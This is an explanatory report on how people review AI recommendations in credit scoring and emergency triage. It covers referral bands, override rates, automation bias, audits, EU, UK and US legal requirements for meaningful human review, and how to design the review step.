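# Human Review of AI Recommendations in Credit Scoring and Medical Triage: Design, Cost and Audit Results

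## How AI recommendations reach a human reviewer in lending and triage

Credit scoring turns what a lender knows about an applicant into a number that ranks the applicant by risk of default. Medical triage sorts patients by urgency, so that the sickest get care first. In both fields, software now recommends decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or how soon to see a patient. These recommendations often require human review, which means that a qualified person examines the recommendation and has the power to change it before it takes effect. The reviewer may be a loan officer, an underwriter, a nurse or a doctor. A reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override.

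### From application to loan decision

When an applicant on parental leave asks a bank for a mortgage, the bank gathers data on income, debts and past repayment from the application form and from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of how people repay. A scoring model then turns the data into points. *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter in the credit card examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the classic design. The modeller compares past customers who repaid with those who did not and picks out the characteristics that separate them, such as time with the current employer or level of debt. Each possible answer earns a number of points, and the applicant's points add up to a score.

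Calibration turns the score, which so far only ranks people, into a probability of default, using the rate at which earlier borrowers with similar scores defaulted. The lender then chooses a cut-off score to balance revenue against losses, refusing applicants below it and lending to those at or above it. Suppose that a loan which performs earns the lender $500 and a loan which defaults costs it $4,500. If *p* is the probability of default, lending pays when 500(1 − *p*) is greater than 4,500*p*, or when *p* is under 10%. Applicants at 3% or 40% are easy cases, but at 9% or 11% a small error in the model can change the decision. Some banks therefore send applicants with scores around the cut-off to a person. The FDIC calls such ranges of scores cut-off bands; the more general name is the referral band. The system approves or declines applicants outside the band on its own.

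*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) based on industry interviews, reports that German banks commonly show the result as a traffic light. Green means approval and red means refusal, and front-desk staff cannot change either result. Yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who reads it individually and decides. The parental-leave case comes from these interviews. An adviser had assumed that the bank could not offer such parents a mortgage, until a caseworker suggested processing the application manually. A drop in income with an ordinary explanation is an example of soft information, meaning facts about an applicant that are hard to put into data fields. HIIG also found that most of these systems run on fixed if-then rules and that adaptive AI is still uncommon in credit checks. This difference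 matters less to the analyst than one might expect, because both kinds of system show the same yellow light.

The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process*, from the same 2007 manual, distinguishes two kinds of override. In a low-side override, the lender approves an applicant who fell short of the system's criteria, and in a high-side override, it declines one who met them. The lender may act on information from outside the score, a special bank policy, or its own judgement.

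The override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers change. The FDIC's formula divides by all applicants instead, which can give a much lower figure. If there are 10,000 applications and reviewers change 200 of the 1,000 recommendations referred to them, the override rate is 20%, but the FDIC's formula gives 2%. A pure yellow signal also complicates the measure, because it recommends no decision that a reviewer could override.

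*AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for matching oversight to risk, proposes that a loan officer or risk manager make the final decision on bank loans and have the power to pause the system if there are signs of systemic bias. This arrangement, which the framework calls human-in-command, does not rely on a band.

### From arrival to a place in the queue

Hospital triage normally has no counterpart to the automatic approval, since a nurse assesses each patient who arrives. Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which assigns an acuity level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. (The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its share at 94% of departments; *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* gives more than 70%.)

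Suppose a woman of 45 comes in with moderate abdominal pain and a pulse of 112. The nurse works through four questions in order:

- Does she need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, she is level 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, or is she confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, she is level 2.
- How many kinds of resource will her care take? None means level 5, one means level 4, more than one means level 3. Blood tests and a scan count as two, so she starts at level 3.
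- Are her vital signs outside the normal range? An adult pulse above 100 is, so the nurse considers moving her up.

The Emergency Nurses Association describes the triage result as a "summative clinical judgment", and the last question only prompts a second look. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that triage nurses have three to five minutes to combine the patient's complaint, vital signs and history.

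In triage, AI offers a second opinion on the triage level. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Danaher companies, describe a tool used in three American emergency departments. It takes in the patient's age, sex, way of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems, and estimates the probability of critical care (death in hospital or a stay in intensive care), emergency surgery and admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the tool suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The suggestion appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with reasons in ordinary language, and the nurse may assign that level or another.

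ESI levels 3 to 5 are based on the resources a patient is expected to need, whereas the tool's are based on the chance of admission, so a nurse may override the tool only because the two use different criteria. The nurse also sees the patient. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that AI's inability to quantify non-verbal cues and "soft skills" remains a major barrier to professional trust.

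Patients with a high-acuity level then go first, those with a low-acuity level often go to a fast track for simple cases, and those in the middle typically wait longer. The ESI sets no waiting times, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales. Even where there is a time limit, patients can wait longer. In *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, a study of three Danish departments, a nurse describes patients in the green category waiting six hours when the maximum should be four.

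### Appeals, samples and monitoring

Organisations also assign people to automated decisions at other stages, and "human oversight" can refer to any of them. An appeal happens after the decision, and only if the affected person asks for one. In draft guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, since September 2026 the Information Commission), uses "human involvement" for work done while the organisation is still making the decision and "human intervention" for a reconsideration on request. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) describes a bank whose automated decision-making (ADM) system uses spending and repayment data to decide whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. No person looks at the case unless the customer challenges the outcome, so the bank offers an appeal but has no human review.

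When reviewers check a sample, they examine some decisions and the rest go through unexamined, which is why the ICO does not accept ad hoc spot checks as meaningful involvement. Spot checks do not count as intervention either, because the affected person must initiate an intervention, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026).

Monitoring looks at the system as a whole, using measures such as whether delinquency still rises as scores worsen and how often appeals succeed. It can lead a bank to move its cut-off or replace a model, but it comes too late for applicants the system has already refused. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025*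 (2025) adds that a person's presence does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

Appeals of this kind are poorly suited to triage because the ICO allows organisations up to a month to answer a challenge, and a patient in a waiting room may need care in less than an hour. Triage relies on reassessment instead. If the patient's condition changes before a doctor or other provider takes over, the nurse can change the triage level and should document why.

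### Errors, and who bears them

A lender loses money when it approves a borrower who defaults. The borrower can also end up with debts they cannot afford and, if a home secures the loan, face foreclosure. If the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, that person goes without the loan and the lender misses a profit it never learns about.

A reviewer can cause either error as well as prevent it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who reviews only the predictions that the model flags as uncertain. The most troubling case there for discrimination is when the model leans towards approval and the reviewer refuses. If reviewers do this more often to applicants from a protected group, those applicants can end up worse off than under the model alone.

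Under-triage, rating a patient as less urgent than the condition warrants, harms that patient, who waits while others go first. The delay can be deadly in aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* cites estimates of 0.5% to 2% mortality for each hour after symptoms begin when the tear is in the part nearest the heart. Over-triage, rating a patient as more urgent than the condition warrants, mostly harms other people. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* describes treatment areas that fill with less urgent patients while sicker ones stay in the waiting room. A nurse therefore cannot avoid harm by rating every patient as more urgent.

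Reviewers may trust a recommendation too much or too little. Automation bias, first described in aviation research, means accepting a machine's output with too little checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, as it was for 12 of the mammograms, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The product was a simulation, and its first ten suggestions were all correct in order to build trust, so the drop may be a different size in a working clinic. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when it is the better guide. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining the gullet,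 examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were more reluctant to trust them. It remains unclear which people are prone to each tendency. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* cites some studies in which people preferred human decisions to better algorithmic ones, and others in which non-experts preferred the algorithm while experts did not.

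### When the right answer becomes known

Lenders find out slowly whether they were right to approve a loan, and they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. FICO scores, the best-known credit scores in the United States, rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent in the next 24 months, so today's scores can't be fully checked for two years. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives 2012 figures for LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub received 390,644 applications, rejected 337,277 of them (86%) and made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. None of the 180,903 applicants with scores below 660 received a loan, so there were no repayment outcomes for that group.

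Modellers fill in the missing outcomes for rejected applicants with reject inference, which means making assumptions about how those applicants would have behaved. The FDIC considers it too expensive to lend to them just to find out. Modellers can instead test only on approved applicants, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points to research in which such tests systematically misrepresented a model's accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. The same gap affects any assessment of the human reviewer. When an analyst approves someone the system would have refused, the lender eventually sees how the loan turned out, but it gets no such evidence when the analyst refuses someone the system would have approved.

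Triage has nearly the reverse problem. Hospitals can usually find out what happened to a patient, often within days, but the outcome does not settle which triage level was right. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, point out that the field has no standard criteria for acuity. Many studies use outcomes such as death or intensive care. These miss the patient with renal colic, the severe pain of a kidney stone, who will survive but should not wait, and the patient unresponsive from low blood sugar, who belongs in level 1 but may go home after treatment. Other studies ask experts, who disagree with each other and may use information from later in the visit. Written test cases supply selected facts that a nurse would have had to find.

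Error rates depend partly on how errors are defined. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition that counts only harm.

### Kinds of audit

An audit is a structured check of a decision process against stated criteria, done by the organisation itself, an outside assessor or a regulator. Banks begin with model validation, in which someone independent of the model's designers examines how the model was built, monitors its use and compares its forecasts with actual results. FDIC examiners test the bank's validation work rather than validating the models themselves. The bank's own auditors check underwriting, whether software or people carry it out.

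Supervisory examiners also look at exceptions, which are loans that break the bank's own policy. A high volume can mean that standards are slipping, and a near absence can mean that the policy is too general to set clear limits. Fair-lending reviews check whether similar applicants received similar treatment. Overrides matter in these reviews because using them inconsistently may result in unlawful discrimination, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process*.

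In triage audits, experts usually re-rate patients from their records, or researchers compare the assigned triage levels with outcomes, and they count the patients whose level looks wrong. Sibilio and colleagues plan to have experts assess triage levels in real time while observing routine triage in seven Swiss departments, and expect final results in 2029. Health regulators also inspect services. The EDPS cites a 2018 report in which the Care Quality Commission, a British health regulator, raised concerns about the safety of Babylon Health's symptom-checking chatbot.

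Unlike these checks, seeded cases directly measure how often a reviewer catches a wrong recommendation. An auditor slips in test cases with a known wrong recommendation and counts how many the reviewers correct. The mammogram experiment worked on the same principle.

Audit results are often reported as a pass rate, which can mean the share of audited cases that meet the criteria or the share of audited organisations that do. These two rates can differ widely. For example, if an auditor fails any lender with defects in more than 5% of its files, and every lender has defects in 6%, 94% of the files pass but none of the lenders do.

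## What the law counts as human review

Auditors take many of their criteria from statutes, court rulings and official guidance. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London local-government technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, identifies two legal roles for human review in the UK, which are also useful for describing the law elsewhere. A review can determine whether a decision counts as automated, and so which rules apply to it. It can also be a legal duty in itself. For example, a lender whose analyst reads every referred file may fall outside the rules on automated decisions. A hospital that uses a high-risk AI system in the EU will have to put someone in charge of overseeing it, whether or not its decisions count as automated. US federal law mostly gives human review neither role in lending or triage. It requires lenders to explain refusals and regulates some medical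 software as a device, but largely lets banks and hospitals decide how to use human reviewers.

### When a score is already a decision: the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

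The law restricts automated decisions more tightly when they use health data. A hospital that let software assign acuity levels alone would need either each patient's explicit consent, which an unconscious patient can't give, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Triage therefore depends more on a nurse's review to be legal than lending does on an analyst's, since a bank can at least argue that its contracts require automation.

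Article 22 does not define "solely". European data protection authorities clarified the term in 2018 guidelines, under which the person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2019 summary, the ICO added that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the recommendation but have to weigh it up, interpret it and take other factors into account.

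In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and got only a general answer. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The Court also found that SCHUFA's reading of the law would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how the bureau had calculated the score, and the bureau, which did know, would not have to explain it.

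A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person at the lender is involved. This depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, and the Court gave no percentage. Under the German traffic-light system, a red result that front-desk staff cannot change looks solely automated even without the *SCHUFA* ruling. The ruling matters more for the yellow files. An analyst who weighs the score alongside payslips and the reason for a missed payment has a much stronger claim to be making the decision than one who refuses nearly everyone below a certain score.

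*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to her data. Showing how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not. An assessor that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

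The judgment concerns the customer's rights and sets no standard for reviewers, but it affects them in practice, because an analyst who cannot find out which facts most affected the score will struggle to question or explain it. If a bank had refused the parent on leave described earlier, a useful explanation might be that the application would have passed on the parent's usual salary.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further for the loans it covers, which do not include ordinary mortgages. Sargeant notes in *Mind the Gap* that it gives borrowers a right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated creditworthiness assessment. Borrowers can also ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. These rights apply where the assessment involves automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid them by adding an analyst. The directive requires member states to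 apply it from 20 November 2026. Sargeant also reports that the EU is considering a simpler Article 22, although Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, still described the article as the governing restriction in October.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including both subjects of this report. In the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect fraud. Point 5(d) covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". According to *Recital 58*, these systems are high-risk because they make decisions in very critical situations for life and health. A tool that sorts routine requests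 at a family doctor's surgery does not obviously count as "emergency" triage, though it may be high-risk as a medical device.

Providers can claim an exemption from high-risk classification for Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work. The exemption is not available if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. Credit scoring is profiling, so a credit-scoring system remains high-risk even if an analyst signs off on the score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a passage on preventing circumvention of the exemption.

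Article 14 requires the provider to build a system whose overseers can understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case, and to stop the system. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to over-rely on it, particularly if it gives recommendations for people to act on. The duty is to make this awareness possible, so a nurse who follows a bad suggestion does not breach Article 14, but a warning that everyone clicks away might not satisfy it.

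Article 26 applies to the deployer, meaning the bank or hospital that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Neither article expressly requires a log of overrides.

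Neither requires a person to examine each recommendation before it takes effect. Oversight has to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, and in some settings monitoring might be enough. The AI Act does require case-by-case review for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lenders and hospitals could therefore meet the Act's oversight duties and still have an Article 22 problem because nobody looked at the individual file.

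These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classified under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Credit scoring and emergency triage both fall under Annex III, so the December 2027 date applies to them.

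Triage software can also be a medical device, and the National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the August 2028 date. December 2027 is still the safer assumption for such a tool, because the later date for devices does not remove it from Annex III.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The replacement has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is an issue in almost every scored credit application.

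Failing the test has different consequences in lending and triage. A lender may now make significant decisions automatically, provided it tells applicants about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Many lenders whose review fails the test therefore owe applicants these safeguards. If the decision uses health data or another special category, the Act forbids full automation unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. A failed review can therefore make a hospital's triage decision unlawful.

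The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined. In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO gives five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

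Reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision, and the organisation should record how they were involved. Designing the system or entering data does not count as human review. The review must take place before the organisation applies the decision to the person. The draft sets no minimum length for a review, so a triage nurse's assessment is not ruled out just because it is brief.

One of the ICO's examples sets a fairly low bar. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the example does not mention the manager asking why the employee was late. The 2019 summary seemed to set a higher bar, because it mentioned "additional other factors". Under the HR example alone, an underwriter might meet the standard by reviewing the same data the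 model used, without looking for soft information.

None of this is final. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the older guidance remains available in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) until the new text is ready. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more weight than ordinary guidance (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The ICO was still gathering evidence for the code in the autumn (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

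Sargeant's main criticism of the new test is that without a definition of meaningful involvement, firms have an incentive to add token reviewers to avoid accountability. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) gives this concern some support, referring to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Ministers can define the term by regulation, and could use that power either to rule out a weak form of review or to declare it meaningful.

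Lenders probably have less incentive to stage a sham review than the criticism suggests. Under the old Article 22, a sham review could help a lender get around a general prohibition. That prohibition no longer applies to most credit decisions, so a sham review now saves the lender only the cost of the safeguards. It largely remains for decisions that involve health data, so the incentive to evade it remains there too.

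Sargeant would prefer a right to reasons for every adverse credit decision, whether a person or a machine made it. This proposal follows an American model.

### Reasons for refusal in US lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An applicant refused credit is entitled to the specific principal reasons. A lender does not meet this requirement by citing its internal standards or saying that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score. For consumer loans, the lender must keep the application records for 25 months after giving notice.

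These rules do not require a lender to have a reviewer, but if it has one, the official commentary on Regulation B affects which reasons it must give a refused applicant. When a score alone leads to refusal, the reasons must relate to the factors in the score. When the applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must relate to what the officer considered. When the score falls in a "gray band" (this report's referral band) and a person assesses the application and refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment. The lender therefore needs to know what the reviewer considered, which it will hardly know without some record.

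Bank supervisors used to give more direct guidance on overrides. In a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, treated overrides as exceptions that a bank should control. It expected banks to have a policy on overrides, track their number and the reasons for them, and monitor how the resulting loans performed. It also expected banks to use overrides consistently, for fair-lending reasons.

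The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April as Bulletin 2026-13, withdrew the 1997 text. The OCC wrote the new guidance jointly with the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2. It covers the development, validation, monitoring and governance of models, mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A conventional scorecard is covered because it rests on statistics, but many of the if-then systems that HIIG found in German banks might not be.

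On 4 November 2026, the OCC addressed much of the excluded AI in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is a recent executive order's term for AI, so the framework covers present-day systems. The OCC (2026) includes credit decisions among the uses it considers and suggests that riskier uses may warrant more direct human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's two forms of oversight. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before it is used, which matches human review in this report. "Human-on-the-loop" means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Banks may choose between them according to the consequences, reversibility and volume of the decisions.

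The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no new expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use it to assess themselves. It may still influence them, because banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not binding, as Schroeder observes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

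Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to the OCC's AI framework within weeks. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group complained that the framework does not address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group also considers the framework inconsistent on whether AI is a separate risk, and believes it omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible.

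Regulation B already requires specific reasons for refusing credit, and Morrison Foerster notes that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. The objection about unexplained refusals could therefore mislead readers about the law, but it is right about the framework, which lacks a clear instruction to examiners to check those reasons. The complaint about boards is stronger. In Morrison Foerster's summary, directors and senior managers "may" set a risk appetite for AI and identify accountable executives, which is much weaker than saying that they are accountable for the results.

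### California and Colorado

California has perhaps the clearest definition of a reviewer. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

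If the reviewer does not meet the law's requirements in a significant decision, such as one about lending or health care, the business must give notice before using the technology and answer questions about how it works. It must also let people opt out, though it can usually avoid this by offering an appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision.

Much of the data in a loan file or a triage record falls outside the definition, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law and most patient information covered by medical privacy laws. The definition is still a useful model because it defines "meaningful" by three things that someone can check.

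Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law also provides for human review after an adverse outcome, but because that review happens on appeal, it would not count as human review in the sense used here.

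### Whether a clinician can check the advice: the FDA

For triage software in the United States, the main federal question is whether it is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes clinical decision support software that meets several criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. The important one here is Criterion 4, which requires that health professionals be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, and that the maker not intend them to rely primarily on the recommendation when diagnosing or treating a patient.

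The latest guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version three weeks old. To meet Criterion 4, the maker should explain in plain language who the software is for and which patients it covers, and describe the logic and data behind its recommendations. The clinician also needs time to use this material. According to the CITI Program, a training organisation, the FDA's position is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails because clinicians cannot check the basis for its recommendations in time.

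The FDA's 2022 guidance addressed urgency under Criterion 3, which concerns software that supports or provides recommendations to a professional. The 2026 guidance removed that passage. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that the restriction has moved to Criterion 4, and that some readers were wrong to take the removal as a relaxation. The guidance still treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also finds the FDA's overall approach unchanged, and notes that the agency has still not defined "time-critical".

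The FDA would probably regard the tool that Levin and colleagues describe as a device. The tool gives its reasons in ordinary language, which should help with Criterion 4, but it estimates the risk of death or intensive care, and the nurse has a few minutes for the entire assessment. The National Law Review notes that the agency will also consider the level of automation, so a tool that filled in the acuity level by default might be more likely to count as a device than one that waited for the nurse's own rating.

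Device status allows the FDA to require evidence of safety and effectiveness from the tool's maker. It does not prohibit the tool or require the hospital to have a nurse review its output. The regime therefore covers whether the design makes review possible, not whether any particular nurse reviews the output.

### The regimes compared, and an underwriter who never overrides

"None set" in the table means that the regime has no specific requirement for the reviewer on that point.

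| Regime and status in December 2026 | Knowledge | Information | Time | Authority | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: in force | Competence to change the decision | All relevant data | Early enough to change the decision | To change the decision | The organisation must be able to show compliance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and emergency triage | The system's capacities and limits; awareness of automation bias | Output that the overseer can interpret | None set | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | System logs, for at least six months |
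| UK Act: in force; ICO guidance in draft | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision applies; no minimum length | Discretion to alter the decision | How the reviewer was involved |
| US Regulation B: in force | None set | Enough to give specific reasons for refusal | Notice generally within 30 days | None set | Application records, for 25 months |
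| OCC guidance of April and November 2026: not enforceable | None set | None set | Before use, if the bank chooses human-in-the-loop | To approve the output, or to intervene when monitoring | None set |
| California: full compliance from 1 January 2027 | How to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Before the decision | To make or change the decision | None set for each review |
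| FDA guidance: current, non-binding | Ability to understand the basis of the advice | Intended use, patients, logic and data | Enough to check the basis | Freedom not to rely primarily on the advice | None set for each review |

Suppose an underwriter reviews 1,000 applications from a referral band in a year. The system recommends approval or refusal for each, and she can override it but never does.

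Her override rate of zero proves little over a short period. If she would disagree with 2% of recommendations when reading carefully, the chance of no overrides in 50 files is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Over 1,000 files it falls to about two in a billion, assuming the files are independent. So after a year it is fairly safe to conclude that she disagrees with the system less than 2% of the time. That could be because she isn't really reading the files, or because she reads them and finds the system right. The second explanation is harder to believe in a referral band, which exists because those cases are close.

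In the UK, the reviewer's formal power to override the system would not settle whether her review counts. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) sets out the regulator's earlier view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. Even if she routinely agrees, notes showing that she checked an odd income figure and rang an employer before agreeing with a refusal would be good evidence of genuine assessment. If the file contains only a time stamp and a click, she has no such evidence, and the lender would owe those applicants the safeguards for automated decisions if their refusals counted as solely automated.

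An EU lender with the same empty files would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. If the recommendation came from a credit bureau's score, the bureau could also be responsible for an automated decision under *SCHUFA*. The reviewer's record will matter less under the AI Act once it applies, because its articles concern what she can do and whether she has the training, authority and support to do it. A year without overrides would be a good reason to investigate automation bias, but would not in itself breach the Act.

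California's definition is more definite where it applies. The reviewer has the authority and may well know how to read the score, but she is not involved in the decision if she does not analyse the score alongside the other relevant information. The OCC's framework would let an examiner ask about her work but would not make the bank liable for the answer. Regulation B creates a more awkward problem for the lender, which must give reasons from both the score and her assessment for each refusal in the gray band. If she made no assessment, the lender can give only the reasons from the score.

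## Designing the review step

A lender designing a review step has to decide which cases the underwriter will see, whether she will give her own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, what her screen will show, and what the system will record. By thinking these choices through, the lender can avoid finding out later that it can't tell whether she reads her files. It also has to decide how much time and authority to give her. A hospital faces the same choices in triage.

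### Which cases go to a reviewer

Reviewing every case is the simplest rule and the easiest to defend in law. Triage mostly works this way already, because a nurse sees each patient. In lending, most files would be easy. If the system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer reads 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one and will be tempted to read faster. The warning sign is that review times shrink over the months while the override rate falls towards zero.

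A lender could instead review only refusals, and a hospital only low-urgency ratings. Reviewers then spend their time where an error hurts the applicant or patient most. They can also do less harm, since they can turn a refusal into an approval but can't refuse someone the model would have accepted. The lender eventually learns how overrides turned out, because each one can lead to a loan. But wrong approvals go unseen, including loans that borrowers can't afford. In triage, the same rule catches under-triage but misses over-triage. If reviewers are too generous, borrowers approved on review will default much more often than others near the cut-off, and in a hospital the high-acuity queue will keep growing.

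A referral band saves more of the reviewer's time by sending her only the close cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* analyses two versions of this idea under UK law. In selective abstention, the system hides its prediction when it is uncertain, and the person decides unaided. In selective friction, the person always sees the prediction, but a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. (The yellow light in German banks, which comes without a recommendation, is closer to abstention.)

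The paper measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy. If *p* is the model's probability that an applicant will default, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and highest, at 1, when the predicted probability of default is 50%. The lender chooses a threshold, and the system withholds or flags every prediction with entropy at or above it. A threshold of 0.81, for example, covers default probabilities from about 25% to 75%.

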